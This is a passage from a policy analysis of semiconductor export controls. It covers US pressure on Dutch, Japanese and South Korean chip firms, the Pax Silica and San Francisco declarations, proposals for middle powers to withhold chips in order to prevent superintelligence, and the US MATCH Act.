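The United States largely meets these conditions in chips. American companies dominate several production steps, the Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse licences and punish violators, and the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends its authority abroad. Under the theory, an ally need not agree with the reason for a restriction, because a Dutch company that depends on American parts, for example, needs them regardless of the Dutch government's views on misaligned AI.

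However, America does not control every hub. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, counts more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region holds over 65 per cent of the world market. The Dutch government has legal authority over ASML and a licensing law to exercise it. Farrell and Newman's theory therefore explains why allies are vulnerable to American pressure, but it also implies that some have leverage of their own.

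### One Dutch scanner under American law

The NXT:1980Di is an immersion DUV scanner that ASML assembles in the Netherlands. It aligns one layer on another to within about 1.6 nanometres. The Dutch order of 2023 covered scanners that align layers to within 1.5 nanometres, so ASML could at first ship the NXT:1980Di to China without a Dutch licence.

American officials controlled exports of the machine through its American parts. ASML owns Cymer, a San Diego company that makes light sources for its scanners. Under the de minimis rule, the Bureau normally ignores American parts in a foreign product bound for China if they make up no more than 25 per cent of its value. In October 2023 the Bureau lowered this threshold to zero for immersion scanners with an alignment error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips and the exporting country did not control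 them itself. After that, any controlled American part in such a scanner was enough to require an American licence.

The FDPR can reach a machine however small the value of its American parts. In December 2024 the Bureau wrote a version specifically for chipmaking equipment. To apply it to a Dutch scanner, an exporter works through four questions:

1. Is the scanner on the American list of controlled equipment? Advanced immersion scanners are.
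2. Does it depend on American technology in a way the rule covers? It does if ASML made it directly with specified American software or technology. It also does if it contains a chip from a factory whose essential equipment derives from such technology. A scanner contains many chips, and nearly every chip factory uses American tools.
3. Is the scanner going to China or to another country under an American arms embargo?
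4. Does the exporting country have an exemption?

If the answer to the first three is yes and the country has no exemption, the exporter needs a licence from Washington. The Elcano Royal Institute writes that the rule stops allied firms from selling China goods made with even a minimal amount of American technology. This overstates the rule's reach, because it covers only goods on the list and exempts some countries. The Bureau exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls of their own, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The Bureau can withdraw an exemption, which gives the Dutch and Japanese governments a reason to keep their controls close to the American ones.

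By then the Dutch government had already taken over the licensing of the 1980Di by widening its export controls in September 2024. ASML said it would apply to The Hague instead of Washington to export this model and the older 1970i. The Netherlands regained authority over the export of a Dutch product, but only by adopting a restriction that American officials had designed.

### What the AI Action Plan demanded

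The White House stated the threat openly in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It wanted allies to "follow U.S. controls, and not backfill", and it named the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) and "secondary tariffs" as tools against those that backfilled. A secondary tariff is a duty on a country's goods imposed because of its dealings with a third country. For example, Japanese cars might face a higher U.S. tariff because a Japanese toolmaker had sold equipment to China.

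This threat reaches companies that escape the FDPR by building machines without American inputs, because their governments have other exports to protect. It is also cruder, since the cost would fall on industries unrelated to chips, and an American president would have to be willing to start a trade dispute with an ally over a single sale.

The plan also asked the State Department to lead a diplomatic strategy to persuade allies to adopt complementary controls across the supply chain. The White House preferred agreements among small groups of countries to relying on large treaty bodies. It also wanted new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, because existing rules mostly covered complete systems. In return, countries that joined an American AI alliance could buy American chips, models and software as a package, regardless of their views on AI safety.

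### Dutch and Japanese compliance since 2019

The Dutch refusal to let ASML sell an EUV machine to China is the best-known early case. According to a Reuters investigation published in January 2020, the Dutch government had granted a licence for the sale in 2018. American officials examined whether they could block it under their own law, but an audit found that American parts made up less than 25 per cent of the machine's value. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then lobbied the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and during Rutte's visit to the White House in July 2019 an American official gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and ASML did not ship the machine.

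This case supports the prediction that allies follow, but it fits Farrell and Newman's theory less well than people often assume. The United States lacked legal authority over the machine and had to rely on its wider relationship with the Netherlands. Rutte may have feared the consequences of refusing, or he may have found the intelligence convincing. The decision came four years before the Bletchley summit and had nothing to do with safety institutes.

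The bargaining over the 2023 controls was slower. American companies lost Chinese sales in October 2022 while their Dutch and Japanese competitors mostly kept theirs, so Washington needed an agreement quickly. It had some immediate leverage, because the new rule also restricted what American citizens could do. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. But Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, said in November 2022 that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one for one, and her 2023 order left out ASML's 1980Di machine.

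In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the United States had told allies it might use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) if ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron kept supplying China with advanced technology. The Dutch government took over licensing of ASML's 1980Di machines that September, and in December the US Bureau of Industry and Security exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its new equipment rule. This looks like a bargain in which the two allies accepted tighter controls and continued to issue their own licences. It is hard to say how much the threat contributed, because neither government has published its side of the talks.

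The Netherlands and Japan adopted only some of the American controls, and did so late. The Dutch order took effect almost eleven months after the American rule, and the older scanners came under Dutch control a year after that. Chinese factories used the time to buy equipment, and China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. A partner's agreement does much less to delay a rival after two years of stockpiling than it would have at the start.

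Dutch policy may also have causes other than coercion. The Dutch government told members of parliament that national security considerations are decisive in export control. If Dutch officials have their own reasons to fear Chinese military use of advanced chips, they would restrict some exports without any threat from Washington. That would still support the prediction that allies stay aligned with Washington on chip controls despite a disagreement over AI safety, but Dutch policy would follow the American position only as far as the two governments agreed in their assessments of China.

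### South Korea's exposure

South Korean companies face American controls more directly than Dutch or Japanese ones. In December 2024 the Bureau required licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that moves more than two gigabytes per second per square millimetre. All the HBM then in production exceeded this level. The Bureau used the FDPR to apply the rule to memory made abroad, and South Korea had no exemption. Samsung, which had been selling HBM to Chinese customers, therefore needed Washington's permission to send them Korean memory, whether or not the South Korean parliament passed any law.

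Samsung and SK Hynix also own large memory factories in China. Samsung makes storage chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi. These plants need a steady flow of American tools, spare parts and service to keep running. The one-year authorisations the companies received in October 2022 protected them at first. In 2023 the Bureau replaced these with an open-ended status called validated end user, which let suppliers ship approved equipment to the plants without separate licences.

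In August 2025 the Bureau announced that it would end this status for the Korean plants on 31 December. It intended to grant licences for running the existing factories, but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology. In late December, Reuters reported that the United States had approved equipment shipments for 2026 under annual licences, which let the plants keep working but required their owners to reapply each year.

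The companies have kept to these terms, which makes South Korea the clearest case of an ally complying because it depends on the United States. The Elcano Royal Institute likewise attributes Korean restraint on memory sales and plant upgrades to direct pressure from Washington. South Korea founded an AI safety institute during the same period, and there is no sign that the institute's work affected the licences. But the Korean cases are weak evidence of whether Seoul would choose to restrict exports on its own, because American officials controlled the permissions and the South Korean government mainly negotiated over how much its companies would lose.

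### Pax Silica, from six allies to the European Union

Pax Silica is an American attempt to turn this dependence into a partnership. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the founding declaration with the United States. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the Washington summit but did not sign, according to *Pax Silica*, a report from the South Korean public broadcaster KBS World. The Elcano Royal Institute lists both as founding members, but KBS World is probably right about the Netherlands, since a Dutch minister signed the declaration six months later.

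According to a copy of the declaration published by the Lithuanian government, the signatories would "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. They also recognised the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" that protect sensitive technologies. The word "respective" leaves each government with its own export rules.

The Elcano Royal Institute thinks the partnership divides countries into allies and clients. Clients can buy American chips on ordinary commercial terms, while allies help build the technology and would come first if supplies ran short. An ally that refused to cooperate on export controls might fear losing that priority. The institute also notes that, in the same month as the launch, the United States relaxed one of its own restrictions by authorising sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading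 AI chip, to approved Chinese customers.

More European governments joined Pax Silica in June 2026, at a second summit in Washington. Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state who designed the initiative, announced that the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had joined, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reported that Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, took part in the EU's signing ceremony, and that the German and Greek ambassadors represented their countries. Finland and Sweden had already joined on their own.

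The EU's member states had argued for weeks about whether to join Pax Silica. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were in favour, according to NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China*. France was among the strongest sceptics and called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Euronews. France objected to dependence on American suppliers. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), European Commission officials answered that international cooperation would add to Europe's technological sovereignty and noted that the Commission had just adopted measures to strengthen Europe's chip industry.

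The Netherlands had particular reasons to hesitate. Bloomberg reported on 19 June that American officials had recently told ASML they feared China might have obtained one of its top machines, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs cited the report in answers to parliament. ASML said it was fully committed to following the rules. The Dutch government also objected to the MATCH Act, an American bill that would press allies to match US equipment controls. Even so, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed up to Pax Silica in Washington that week. *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) gave economic security and the country's leading role in the chip industry as reasons.

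Europeans also joined during an open dispute about AI itself. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that the US government had placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and did not lift them until the week after the Europeans joined. The Commission was still seeking access to Mythos. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, welcomed talks with the Americans on frontier models and chip supply chains but said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The EU joined the supply-chain partnership while keeping its own AI rules. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that an ally can cooperate on chips despite a dispute over AI regulation.

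The June summit also produced a separate declaration on AI opportunity, which 35 countries signed, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The State Department was therefore also using a supply-chain partnership to promote its view of AI regulation, which caused more trouble with the Europeans in the autumn.

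### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Japan and the United Kingdom had appeared on the Dutch list of signatories to the Paris Declaration six days earlier. If that list is correct, both countries accepted, within a week, a text about loss of control and an American text about protecting supply chains, and apparently saw no conflict between them.

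The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, according to the text published by Tulsa Today. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, where theft or illicit transfer would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. They also include technologies whose unauthorised transfer or misuse could threaten the participants' economic and national security. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and communications networks. The signatories called this protection "a shared endeavor" and did not name China, but Chinese officials took it as aimed at them. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "forming exclusive groupings", according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026).

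Misuse was the closest the signatories came to the concerns of the Bletchley summit. They did not discuss models that escape control or the testing of frontier models. The five proposed working groups would cover the "security and resilience" of Super Intelligence, "pro-innovation policy frameworks", the use of AI in important industries, supply-chain cooperation, and secure hubs for trade. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

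No EU government signed that day. European countries had complained about vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and risks to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The definitions matter because governments may later use them to decide which exports to scrutinize. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* warned that Europeans could end up coordinating restrictions under rules written afterwards, with no guarantee of investment or access to technology in return.

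The argument over "superintelligence" was partly about law. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, and European officials would have had to explain how an American term with no settled definition related to the Act. Many people would also have read the word in its older, more alarming sense. The final text has a footnote stating that for some participants the term refers to artificial intelligence. This let governments sign without adopting the American vocabulary, but it did not settle how the term related to the Act or stop people from reading it in the older sense.

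Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Anews, but they do not seem to have done so on time. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial written in Hong Kong's The Standard the week after the Shenzhen summit, still counted ten signatories out of 26 Pax Silica members. None of the four is known to have signed since. The delay does not amount to a refusal, and all four remained in Pax Silica. But it shows that the EU and its members were willing to make Washington wait when they thought a text might affect their own laws.

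### Declarations and export restrictions

Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the San Francisco Declaration is legally binding, so a government can sign either one without stopping any shipments. The Elcano Royal Institute called the Pax Silica Declaration a signal that introduced no new chip policy, and Bean made a similar criticism in the title of his paper, *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*. The San Francisco signatories reaffirmed cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", so a government with weak export controls could keep the promise without strengthening them.

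Members have also kept their links with China. Within days of signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation on AI with Chinese leaders. The Standard notes that Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026. Because membership requires so little of a country, it is poor evidence of whether that country would give up important sales if Washington asked.

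Those who expect allies to follow Washington can accept all this. The Dutch halted the EUV sale years before Pax Silica existed, and Samsung needs American licences whatever its government signs. According to Tseng, the Bureau of Industry and Security also issued a rule on the day of the San Francisco signing to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Unlike the declaration, which was a request for cooperation, the rule restricted what companies could do with American chips in places such as Singapore and the Emirates.

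This defence is most convincing for goods that American law covers and for allies whose companies would suffer immediately if they refused. It is less convincing for controls that need an allied government to act. The Dutch government told parliament that it wanted agreement with as many countries as possible, but that each country ultimately decides which controls its national security requires. Dutch membership of Pax Silica did not change that position. A stronger test would be whether the Dutch government adopted a new restriction at Washington's request that cost ASML significant sales, when no American rule already covered the same machines.

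## The view that safety-minded allies could lead

The Dutch refusal to let ASML ship an EUV machine to China followed American lobbying, but it worked because no other company could sell one. Some people who fear losing control of AI think countries along the chip supply chain could use this kind of power for their own purposes, withholding chips or the means of making them from anyone building AI that was too dangerous, including American companies. Most people who hold this view worry about superintelligence in the older sense of the word, not the one the White House now uses.

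Their case starts with the small number of suppliers. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, pointed out in Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* that Western countries and like-minded democracies control the supply chain for advanced chips. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the AI supply chain, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control.

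### Why an ally might act before Washington does

Following Washington is easier for middle powers today, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that it could leave them far worse off later. Middle powers here are states with some influence, but much less than the United States or China. In a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager", a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that superpower wins the race to superintelligence. The wager succeeds only if the superpower gets there first, keeps control of what it builds and avoids a major war on the way. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the winner stopped respecting its sovereignty.

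This reasoning depends on the strong assumption that once AI can do most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. If progress levels off before that point, the future becomes much harder to predict, and an ally has less reason to risk a break with Washington.

An ally might also want to slow AI down for economic reasons. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that countries badly placed for an AI-driven economy may be tempted to work against it. He suggests controls on ASML's machines as one way they could do this, but doubts that the controls would serve Dutch or European economic interests. Such countries could enlarge a coalition, but they would probably disagree with its safety-minded members about when to lift the restrictions.

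For allied leadership to work, four things have to be true:

1. Allied governments believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and think the danger is worth a large loss of trade.
2. They control something that AI developers need and cannot soon replace.
3. Enough of them withhold it together that no supplier outside the group can fill the gap.
4. They can bear retaliation for longer than the restricted country can bear the shortage.

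The shortage also has to slow dangerous work, which depends on how much developers can do with the chips they already own.

### Proposals that need American participation

Belfield's plan begins with domestic laws regulating training runs above a set amount of computation. He put the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a processor performs, and described that figure as an emerging standard. A developer planning a larger run would notify its government beforehand and might eventually need approval. If a company refused oversight, the government could stop it from accumulating enough advanced chips to train such a model.

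He then applied the same bargain to countries. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor and certify national regulation. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that met the agency's standards could import state-of-the-art chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would run random checks on who held it. States that already license exports would find much of this familiar, but officials would ask how the buyer's country regulates AI, rather than whether the buyer is Chinese.

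Belfield expected the United States to lead and proposed that it train frontier models jointly with its allies. He wrote in September 2024, when President Biden's executive order required developers to report their largest training runs. Trump has since let companies decide on such cooperation. Belfield's rule, if applied literally, might now stop the United States from importing the processors that TSMC makes for Nvidia. He presumably did not intend this, but it shows how much his plan relied on an American government that wanted to regulate.

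Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that warns of human extinction from AI. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of Belfield's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agreement would have banned it. People could keep using existing models.

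The draft would enforce these limits by controlling AI chips. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many organisations besides the largest developers. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would search for existing chips using electricity data, supply-chain records and whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips from the few factories that make them, and members would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking inputs.

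Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement that the United States and China would run through an executive council. They would consider adding states with "specific leverage over AI development", which might give the Netherlands or Taiwan a seat. They thought that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. MIRI does not think every country has to join, provided the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that their agreement did not yet have the political support it needed.

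In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, asks for less. He wants governments to keep the ability to restrain AI later if they decide they need to. He treats the narrow chip supply chain as an asset for this, and wants governments to allow sales of chipmaking equipment only to places likely to accept future verification. He also wants new chips to have location tracking that owners cannot switch off, and small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips.

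Barnett assumes that the United States and China would each bring in their allies, and lists a more multipolar world among the developments that could make this harder. His advice also conflicts with a common ambition among middle powers to build their own chip factories and depend less on others. Each new advanced factory in another country would be one more place to monitor.

An ally could still follow some of this advice without American help. If the Dutch government regarded uncontrolled AI as a threat to public security, it could plausibly require buyers of ASML's scanners, as a condition of its export licences, to accept monitoring of the chips they make with them. This would be a small form of leadership, and probably the easiest to start.

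### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* contains the fullest plan for acting without initial American or Chinese consent. Countries would sign a binding agreement that would take effect only once the signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. Countries could therefore sign early to show they were willing to act, without provoking a superpower while the group was still weak.

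Chip suppliers would find the population requirement harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together produce more than a fifth of world economic output but have less than a tenth of the world's people. They would need India or several other populous countries, and India has signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. Neither threshold measures control over chips, so a coalition could meet both without the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea, but it would then have few chips or chipmaking tools to withhold.

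Once the agreement was in force, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to all non-members, and imports of AI services from them. For example, if Taiwan belonged and the United States did not, Taiwan could refuse to ship finished processors to American data centres. If Taiwan stayed out, the Netherlands would have to act earlier in the supply chain by refusing TSMC new scanners or servicing. South Korea could withhold high-bandwidth memory, which would probably take effect sooner because every new AI processor needs memory, whereas a factory can keep using the scanners it has.

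Members would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would act at the same time, so that the offender knew what to expect and had to spread any retaliation across the group. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement likewise accepts narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. A government willing to restrict exports might well refuse to sign an agreement that could permit an attack on an American data centre.

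To check compliance, the coalition would use a separate verification framework, such as Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft. Members would accept monitoring of their own chips, but the coalition's inspectors could not enter American or Chinese data centres until those countries joined. Until then, the coalition would have to rely on outside evidence. For sites that governments will not open, Barnett suggests satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and supply-chain records. These methods can help locate a large data centre but reveal much less about what its owner is training.

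A superpower would end the restrictions on itself by joining the framework. As more countries joined, a superpower would lose more by staying out. Each could severely weaken the other by joining first, because the last one outside would be isolated from most of the world economy. However, the plan depends on acting early, because it would be weakest when the danger was greatest. A government that thought superintelligence was close, and expected it to bring total victory, might accept enormous temporary losses.

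### What a buyer would have to do

Under the existing chip controls, a Chinese company can do almost nothing to qualify for the most advanced chips. These proposals would instead make supply depend on conduct that any country could in principle adopt.

| Proposal | Who leads | What supplier states do | Condition for supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | United States and allies | Refuse advanced chips to countries without certified AI regulation | An international agency certifies the buyer's country |
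| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Track new chips; restrict exports of chips and chipmaking inputs | The buyer keeps large groups of chips in monitored facilities and obeys the training limits |
| Barnett | Major governments, above all the United States and China | Limit sales of chipmaking equipment and direct sales to small chip buyers | The receiving country is likely to accept future verification |
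| *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* | Middle powers | Restrict AI hardware and software exports to non-members | The buyer's country joins the verification framework |

Countries that joined would regain access to chips but still could not train larger models. Scher and colleagues want that ban to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. They cite a public statement from late 2025 that set "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support as conditions for proceeding. There is no agreed way to measure such a consensus. Chipmakers could still sell processors for running existing models, but they would lose sales that depend on ever-larger training runs, so supplier states might still be losing revenue long after Washington had accepted the policy.

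### American companies as the main target

A coalition of allies would put most of its new pressure on the United States. China already cannot buy EUV machines or the best American processors, so it would lose less from a further cut-off, while American companies still depend fully on the allied supply chain. Officials in Washington would probably conclude that their allies were helping China catch up, even if the rules applied equally to both countries.

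Equal treatment would answer this objection only if it were real. A coalition could refuse to act until China had accepted the same limits and inspections, but this would give Beijing a veto over the timing. If China joined first and the United States refused, the Netherlands and Japan would be in a coalition with China against the country that protects them. Under the middle-power plan, this prospect is meant to push the last superpower into joining, but it would also give any government that relies on American troops or intelligence a strong reason not to sign.

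The restriction on imported AI services would fall on the coalition's own citizens. Depending on how strict the rules were, companies in Germany or Japan might lose access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini while their competitors elsewhere kept it. Defenders can reply that this loss is small compared with extinction and that outsiders would suffer too as the coalition grew, but this will convince only people who already believe the danger is grave and near.

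Allies could use the same chokepoints in safer ways. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a plan under which middle powers would help the United States stay ahead of China and use American dependence on them to protect their own position. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that middle powers commit to buying one another's AI products, inside Pax Silica where interests converge and alongside it where they need independent capacity. Both plans would let an ally gain something from its position in the supply chain without restraining AI development as such or asking American companies to stop.

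### Acting together and bearing retaliation

Every supplier would prefer that the others give up sales. If South Korea withheld memory, the American firm Micron could sell more of it. Japanese companies could take some of ASML's business in older scanners, although not in EUV. Besides promising to sign, the coalition's members would therefore have to stop their own companies from taking the lost sales, and might have to compensate those that lost the most.

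The plan's 20 per cent thresholds and simultaneous penalties are a reasonable response to part of this problem, because no country has to move first or openly choose the day it confronts Washington. But the United States could still deal with members separately, as it did when it negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments over chip controls. It could offer one member an exemption from tariffs and threaten another's access to American software. A heavy penalty for leaving the agreement might discourage defection, but it would also make governments more reluctant to sign.

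Dylan argues in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that withholding an asset gives a middle power leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace it, would suffer more from losing it than the middle power would from withholding it, and cannot break the middle power's resolve by escalating in trade, finance or security. Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials and concluded that ASML alone gave the Netherlands little leverage. A group that also controlled memory and chip fabrication would hold assets that are harder to replace. The United States could still break the group's resolve by escalating, because several of its members are among the countries to which American military protection matters most.

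### Chips already in data centres

Allied suppliers can refuse to send new chips, but they cannot switch off those a customer already owns. According to Barnett, most AI chips are in American data centres, under American law. Monitoring them would therefore need American consent, whoever started the coalition.

A freeze on new supply would still matter if progress depends on using ever more chips. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times as much computation as it used for GPT-2. Without new chips, a company could not repeat that growth and would have to divide its existing chips between training new models and serving customers. Belfield accepted that his proposals would be much less attractive if that dependence weakened because of better algorithms or training spread across many sites.

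Better algorithms are already weakening chip suppliers' control over AI development. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the slower rate, or just over one year at the faster rate. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into such improvements for this reason, but a chip supplier has no comparable control over ideas developed in California.

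Timing makes the problem worse, because restrictions would have to take effect before anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous model. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train, but only a few can run it afterwards, and nobody can reliably prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett thinks governments may not recognise in advance that such a model is about to be trained. A coalition that gathered members publicly until it reached 20 per cent would also give buyers time to stockpile, as Chinese factories did before the Dutch controls tightened.

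These limits leave allied suppliers with some power to delay AI development, particularly by withholding memory and finished processors, but no power to stop it. A delay could be valuable if governments used it to negotiate inspections, but a cut-off that produced no agreement would gradually lose its effect as algorithms improved and the superpowers built their own supply chains.

### Bills in parliament, but no government policy

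As of early December 2026, no government is known to have adopted any of these proposals. The signatories of the Paris Declaration named loss of control as a risk but did not offer to withhold chips. Support for stronger measures has come mainly from individual legislators.

Britain has the most active group. Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) counts more than 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* reported in July 2026 that politicians in London increasingly shared this view. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, called for Britain to lead a pause. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, recommended that Britain ban superintelligence development at home and then build a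 coalition of states for a global ban.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that would put much of this into law. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that it would create criminal offences, monitor and restrict the precursors of superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The article mentions no controls on chip exports, and bills of this kind very rarely pass without government support. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that eleven MPs also backed an amendment in March 2026 that would give ministers emergency powers, including the power to shut down data centres. Those powers would affect computing power in Britain but not the supply of chips elsewhere.

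In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, even ControlAI distinguishes superintelligence, which it supports banning nationally, from computing power, which it treats as a precursor with many other uses. Countries could ban superintelligence without using the chip supply chain against anyone.

The bill that most directly connects export controls with superintelligence comes from the United States. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Sanders's office, describes a policy of using international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to prevent superintelligence from being developed anywhere. The bill would also set prison terms of up to 20 years for people who tried to evade its prohibitions. Out-Law thought the bill unlikely to make progress under the Trump administration and a Republican majority in Congress.

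## The view that allies will withdraw from American controls

The best evidence for the view that allies will withdraw from American chip controls is that several European governments openly oppose an export-control bill aimed at Chinese chip factories. That bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026, while Senator Sanders's export-control bill has little chance in the present Congress.

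Withdrawal could mean repealing existing controls, approving sales that American officials would refuse, or keeping present rules but rejecting new ones. No allied government is known to have proposed repeal. The Dutch government has so far only rejected further controls, and it is unclear what it would do if Congress tried to overrule it.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Republicans and Democrats introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (MATCH Act) in both houses of Congress in April 2026. It would give allies a fixed time to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, after which the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the original version, which gave allies 150 days and named five Chinese companies: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC,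 Hua Hong and Huawei. It also banned sales anywhere in China of cryogenic etchers, which cut patterns into chips at very low temperatures, and DUV immersion scanners. An amendment later removed the etchers from the nationwide ban.

The congressman who introduced the bill in the House, Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, set out a more detailed version for the Foreign Affairs Committee. It works in four steps:

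1. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, officials list the "key chokepoint" equipment that China cannot make in volume at comparable quality, along with the most important Chinese factories.
2. American diplomats meanwhile ask supplier countries to adopt controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones.
3. By day 240, officials either certify that every supplier country has done so or give Congress a list of those that have not. The commerce secretary can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to comply.
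4. Without that certification, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to equipment exported from the countries on the list.

In June, Baumgartner offered nearly the same text for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The equipment it covers includes scanners that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, apparently regardless of how precisely they align one layer on another. The Dutch order of 2023 excluded ASML's older immersion models because it included an alignment test, so dropping that test would bring in every immersion scanner.

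Companies would need a licence to send this equipment anywhere in China, and officials would refuse applications by default. The text exempts existing factories whose owners are based outside China, which should spare Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi. The restrictions on Chinese toolmakers and on Chinese factories that make advanced chips would cover almost any equipment that can be subject to American law.

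Servicing may matter more than new sales, because a scanner needs it constantly. Baumgartner defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are already barred from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so, even where they could no longer sell the same machine. The MATCH Act would end that difference.

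If an ally refused, Washington would use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) and related powers. The House text keeps the rule's existing tests and also covers machines with any American content, which would include almost every modern scanner. The Commerce Department could also withdraw the exemptions it gave the Netherlands and Japan in 2024, or restrict how foreign toolmakers use essential American components, such as the Cymer light sources in ASML's scanners.

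An ally could end the American controls by adopting equivalent ones. But if it later weakened them, even by approving more licence applications, Washington would have 60 days to reimpose its own. The Dutch government could no longer keep a strict rule on paper and apply it leniently.

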